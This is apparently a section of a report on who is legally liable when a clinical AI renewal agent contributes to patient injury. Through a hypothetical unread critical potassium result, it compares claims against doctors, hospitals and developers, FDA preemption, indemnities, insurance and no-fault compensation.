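Monitoring may prevent future injuries, but a patient whom an agent has already harmed has to sue a clinician, a health system or a company for compensation, and must prove different facts about each. The patient can't sue the software because it is not a legal person. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, notes that no jurisdiction has given AI full legal personhood.

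### The potassium incident

On Monday a 68-year-old woman asks the renewal agent for more lisinopril. Her last potassium result is normal and eleven months old, so the protocol allows a renewal. The agent proposes the renewal and, because her next potassium test is nearly due, orders the test under the standing protocol. She has blood drawn early on Tuesday. At 9:00 a doctor spends two minutes on the proposal and her chart, then approves the renewal.

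At 10:00 the laboratory reports a potassium of 6.9 mmol/L, which can stop the heart. Nobody acts on it. The agent closed the request when the doctor approved the renewal, so it never reads the result. The health system had set up its EHR to send results of the agent's orders to the agent's queue without copying a clinician, and the laboratory's electronic alert goes there too.

The patient collects her new tablets on Tuesday but still has five of the old ones and finishes those first. On Thursday evening she collapses with an abnormal heart rhythm. She spends six days in hospital and needs emergency dialysis.

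### What the regulators would do

Nobody breached the business associate agreement. The agent read only what the contract allowed, under its own identity, and nobody disclosed anything improperly. HIPAA would not help the patient anyway, because it gives individuals no right to sue.

The hospital's duty to report the injury as a device failure depends on which function failed. The renewal proposal probably falls under the FDA's enforcement discretion. An alarm for life-threatening potassium would be a device function, but the developer can reply that it sold a renewal agent and never promised an alarm. A written specification would probably settle that dispute, which is another reason to ask for one before buying.

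The hospital's peer reviewers would have only one practitioner to examine, the doctor whose name is on both the renewal and the test order. That doctor read the chart but never saw the test result. The reviewers might reasonably clear the doctor and close the case while the faulty routing stays in place. A state medical board would also have only that doctor to investigate. The hospital's quality programme is better suited because it can examine the agent and the queue, and CMS could cite the hospital for not examining them.

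A settlement could leave even less of a record. An insurer that pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank, but it files no report if it pays only for the hospital. The doctor therefore has good reason to try to get dropped from the suit, and if that happens, no record in the data bank will link the injury to anyone.

### The claim against the doctor

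Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and so caused her injury. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) defines that standard as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty under similar circumstances. The patient will usually need another doctor to testify about the standard.

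Her claim over the renewal is weak. At 9:00 the latest result was normal, and many competent doctors would have approved it. Causation is an even bigger obstacle, because she took only old tablets before she collapsed and would have taken the same drug if the doctor had refused.

The claim over the missed result is stronger. Courts generally expect clinicians to follow up the tests they order, and a phone call on Tuesday would probably have kept her out of intensive care. The doctor would answer that the agent placed the order and that the result went elsewhere. The claim would depend largely on whether the doctor had already signed the test order, as the standing protocol requires. A doctor who signed it on Monday evening knew a result was coming, and so has a weaker defence than one who had not yet seen the order, although a jury may ask why nobody had signed it.

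Doctors may also face claims for ignoring AI. Iong describes the argument that once a tool is accurate and widely used, failing to use it could be negligent. Mock juries also seem to hold disagreement with AI against doctors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an experiment with two invented cases, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed in the first and a lung cancer in the second. Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed (72.9% in the first case and 78.7% in the second) than when it had agreed with the radiologist.

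Fewer participants sided against the doctor when they learned the AI's error rate. A health system that knows how many of its agent's escalations are unnecessary should therefore keep that figure, because a doctor who dismissed an escalation may need the figure in court. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves. The equivalent with a renewal agent would be repeating blood tests whenever the agent flagged a possible problem.

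### The claim against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for someone else's negligence or for its own. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work. If an employed doctor was negligent, the patient can collect from the hospital without proving that its managers did anything wrong. If the doctor is an independent contractor, the patient usually has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own.

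The renewal agent is not an employee, so this route normally requires a negligent human. Iong discusses a proposal to cover cases without one by treating an autonomous system like a member of staff. The hospital would then be liable for the agent's errors, however carefully it had chosen the product. The proposal would give patients a defendant that can pay damages, but Iong warns that it could discourage hospitals from using AI at all.

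Many states also recognise a hospital's direct duties to patients. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed four: maintaining safe facilities and equipment, choosing competent doctors, overseeing everyone who practises medicine in the hospital, and adopting and enforcing adequate rules. The patient would have to show that the hospital breached such a duty, that it knew or should have known of the danger, and that the breach caused her injury.

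This is probably her best claim. The hospital decided to send critical results to a queue that no person read, and it could have foreseen the danger without knowing anything about language models. She needs an expert to say that a reasonable hospital gets a potassium of 6.9 to a clinician at once, and the hospital's own policy for critical results may well require the same. She does not have to explain why the agent closed the request.

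If the developer's installation guide recommended that routing, the hospital would cite it. This could shift part of the blame to the developer, but it would not excuse a hospital that never tested what happens to a dangerous result.

### The claim against the developer

Product liability covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, a design defect makes every copy unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. A patient injured by a manufacturing defect does not have to prove that the company was careless. Many states require a patient who claims a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

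She can point to a good alternative design, in which the agent keeps each request open until it has read every result it ordered. This change would have cost the developer very little. Her claim over warnings would depend on whether the developer told the hospital that the agent stops watching for results after an approval. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by informing the clinician. The rule makes less sense for a step in which no clinician takes part.

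The developer would argue that the hospital caused the injury by misrouting the alert. That defence is weaker if the developer could foresee the mistake, for example because other customers had made it. A product claim also normally requires the defect to have existed when the product left the maker's control, and Iong notes that developers could blame what a system learned after sale. This second defence would not apply to the renewal agent, which closes requests because its designers chose that rule.

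#### Is the agent a product?

Courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information. An influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), defines a product as tangible personal property but extends the term to other things distributed and used in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

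The distinction in *Garcia*, the Florida case, would help this patient because she objects to how the agent handles a request. It would help less if the agent had given her bad advice in a message, since the developer could argue that the message is information. *Garcia* is a ruling by one trial judge at an early stage of the case, so it does not bind other courts.

If a court refuses to treat the agent as a product, the patient can still sue the developer for ordinary negligence. She then has to prove that the developer's engineers or managers acted unreasonably, and she will need internal records such as test results and complaints from other hospitals.

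#### Does FDA authorisation block the claim?

Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats damages claims as state requirements, so the FDA's decision about a device can block a patient's lawsuit, depending on which regulatory route the device took to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker lead that had 510(k) clearance. It reasoned that the FDA had compared the lead with an older device and had not required any particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked claims over a balloon catheter with premarket approval, because the FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety and its maker could not change the design without permission. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke a federal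 requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

| Status of the failed function | Likely effect on the patient's state claims |
|---|---|
| Not a device, or under enforcement discretion | No FDA authorisation exists that could block them |
| 510(k) clearance | Most can proceed |
| De Novo classification | Less settled, because the FDA weighs safety directly but sets requirements for a whole device type |
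| Premarket approval | Most fail, except those based on a breach of federal requirements |

UpDoc's clearance would therefore give it little protection if its insulin software injured someone. The renewal agent's developer would also have little protection, because it has no FDA authorisation to cite. Protecting manufacturers is reasonable where the FDA has examined the design closely, but it can leave a patient injured by an approved device with no compensation from the manufacturer.

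### Two hundred more approvals

In a variation of this case, the doctor approved this renewal along with 200 others between 8:00 and 9:00 that morning, an average of about 18 seconds each. The action record shows that nobody opened the chart.

Proving that the doctor was careless becomes much easier, but causation does not change. The dangerous result did not exist at 9:00, and the patient would have taken her old tablets anyway. Her lawyer would therefore look for something that a proper review would have revealed. If a nurse had noted on Monday that the patient had been vomiting for three days, a careful doctor might have told the patient to stop taking the drug immediately, including her old tablets. The rushed approval would then have contributed to her injury.

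The hospital's position also gets worse. At two minutes each, 201 renewals take 6.7 hours. If the hospital allowed one hour for them, a jury could find that it had planned a review that nobody could carry out in that time. A doctor who had six hours and used only one would deserve more of the blame.

The developer's best defence is that a doctor makes the final decision. It loses part of that defence, especially if it supplied a button that approves 200 renewals at once. The button is also evidence that the developer did not intend the independent review that Criterion 4 of the decision support exclusion requires. The proposal function might then fall outside the FDA's enforcement discretion, so the button could affect both the lawsuit and the hospital's duty to report.

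Jurors may still focus on the doctor. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because they saw the human operator as in control. Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could improve jurors' view of a doctor. A record of 18-second approvals would probably worsen it.

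### What courts have decided so far

No reported US court decision or publicly known settlement appears to involve a patient injured by a clinical AI agent acting on its own. Malpractice settlements are often confidential, so an early case could have been settled without becoming public. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in June that courts had not settled who is responsible for an AI's prescription renewals, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

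The closest court decisions concern older software. The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) arose from the death of Joshua Sampson, who had visited a clinic that used HeartWise's heart screening. The software used fixed protocols to label each test result normal or abnormal. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, a HeartWise witness testified that no independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic, and that the company did not exercise clinical judgement for the clinic's patients. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

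Developers of agents will want to use the same argument. It fits software that produces a report for a doctor, and it could fit a renewal that a doctor approves. It is much less convincing for the test order or the unread result, because no doctor had a decision to make.

In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a suit by a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery and blamed the design of the hospital's ordering software. The ruling did not find Cerner liable, but it shows that makers of clinical software can face trial over screen designs that lead clinicians into error.

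A developer that advertises its agent as nearly free of errors could face legal action before the agent has hurt anyone. The best-known settlement with a clinical AI company involved no injured patient. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital charts, settled with the Texas attorney general over its claims about how rarely the software invented facts. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain its accuracy figures to customers.

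Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may be the trend in AI cases generally, but the few court decisions involving medicine so far don't establish it.

### Contracts and insurance

The contract between the health system and the developer determines which of them pays in the end. An indemnity clause commits one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that AI vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially when they use customers' data to improve models for other clients. It also advises hospitals to address claims over algorithmic bias explicitly.

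Some contracts instead shift the risk to the customer. A commentary on KevinMD (2026) criticises terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, and calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

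A liability cap can remove most of the value of a broad indemnity. Suppose the developer charges $240,000 a year and caps its liability at 12 months of fees. If the hospital settles with the potassium patient for $1.5 million, the developer pays $240,000 and the hospital pays the other $1.26 million. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract and can sue the developer for the full amount.

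Insurance has gaps too. A doctor's malpractice policy covers the doctor's professional services, and an insurer could argue that this excludes an order the doctor never saw. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. A hospital should ask its insurers in writing whether they cover the agent's test orders, messages and missed results.

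The developer's liability policy needs the same scrutiny. If one faulty update injures a patient at each of 50 health systems and each claim costs $1.5 million, the total is $75 million. A policy with a $10 million annual limit would cover about 13% of that. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a patient who sues two years later may find that the developer has closed and its coverage has lapsed.

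For the renewal agent, a hospital should seek:

- an indemnity for patient injuries that the agent causes, including through errors in the foundation model, with legal costs
- a separate, much higher cap for those injuries
- proof of insurance that names autonomous actions as covered and continues for several years after the contract ends
- the developer's duty to preserve logs and help with the defence

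A small hospital may get none of these. It can still refuse to indemnify the developer for the developer's own mistakes.

Insurers' willingness to cover agents may change the negotiations over liability. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson of CHAI, who sees Doctronic's malpractice policy as a possible sign that technology companies will accept shared liability. One company's policy is weak evidence of a trend, and Anderson describes a current "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for agents and control them.

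### Who should answer

Provider groups told the FDA in October 2026 that developers should be accountable because they are best equipped to evaluate their products. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telehealth group also called for manufacturers to be held accountable. Hospitals add that they can't easily find flaws in a "black box". The argument for developer accountability is weak for the misrouted alert but strong for the agent's repeated closing of requests, since the developer could have found that flaw in testing and corrected it for every customer.

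The AMA goes further on behalf of doctors. In November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Where a health system or insurer requires doctors to use a product, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors, which could make hospitals liable.

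A shield of this kind is fair to the doctor who spent two minutes on the chart and never received the result. In the second version of the incident, whether it is fair depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions call for a separate review of each renewal, the doctor did not follow them, but had little choice if the hospital demanded 201 approvals in an hour. A law would have to distinguish carelessness from overload to avoid either excusing careless doctors or punishing overloaded ones.

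Developers respond that health systems configure the agent, choose who reviews its work and decide how much time reviewers get. A developer can't see how a hospital routes its alerts unless the hospital tells it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to consider whether a human reviews an output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that reviewer is. But a developer that relies on human review should have to show that its product allows it, and a screen built for bulk approval does not.

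Some scholars would divide liability among several parties. Hashimoto and colleagues divide the risks among the AI system, the clinician and the institution that deploys the system, and expect liability to extend to all three. Iong would keep the treating physician primarily responsible when AI only assists, and move towards enterprise liability as the AI becomes more autonomous. Under enterprise liability, the organisations that build and run the system pay for its errors as a cost of doing business, backed by insurance.

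A no-fault fund would compensate patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States already has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If the renewal agent caused one $500,000 injury a year, a levy of about $10 on each of its 52,000 requests would cover it. The patient would probably get her money sooner, but she would still have to prove that the agent caused her injury. That would often be disputed, because lisinopril can raise potassium even when everyone does their job. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same, so the fund would need to set rates by safety record.

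The table compares the parties by what each could have prevented in the potassium incident and whether it could pay.

| Party | What it could have prevented | Whether it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Little, unless the chart held a warning or the doctor had signed the test order | Usually, through malpractice insurance, often about $1 million per claim |
| Health system | The misrouted alert and the rushed reviews | Usually, though a small hospital might struggle |
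| Developer | The early closing of requests, for all its customers at once | Varies from a large company to a start-up with few assets |
| Foundation model's maker | Nothing here, since the model did not fail | Often, but the developer's contract may bar most claims |
| No-fault fund | Nothing directly | Yes, if the levy is high enough |

On both tests, the health system and the developer should bear most of the loss, each for the part it controlled. The doctor should answer for decisions they had a real chance to make. This is close to the AMA's principle, which Tanner describes as placing accountability on the party best able to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Current practice differs, as Anderson says that in most states providers are still the liable party when an AI tool harms a patient.

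Even when fault is divided accurately, the patient may not receive the full award. Suppose a jury awards her $1.5 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 45% to the hospital and 5% to the doctor, but the developer has no money or insurance. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, she receives $750,000. In states with joint liability, she can collect the full award from the hospital, which must then try to recover half of it from the insolvent developer. Requiring developers by law to carry insurance, which the AMA also wants, would protect both the patient and the hospital if the policy limit were high enough to cover patients injured at many hospitals by a single software fault.
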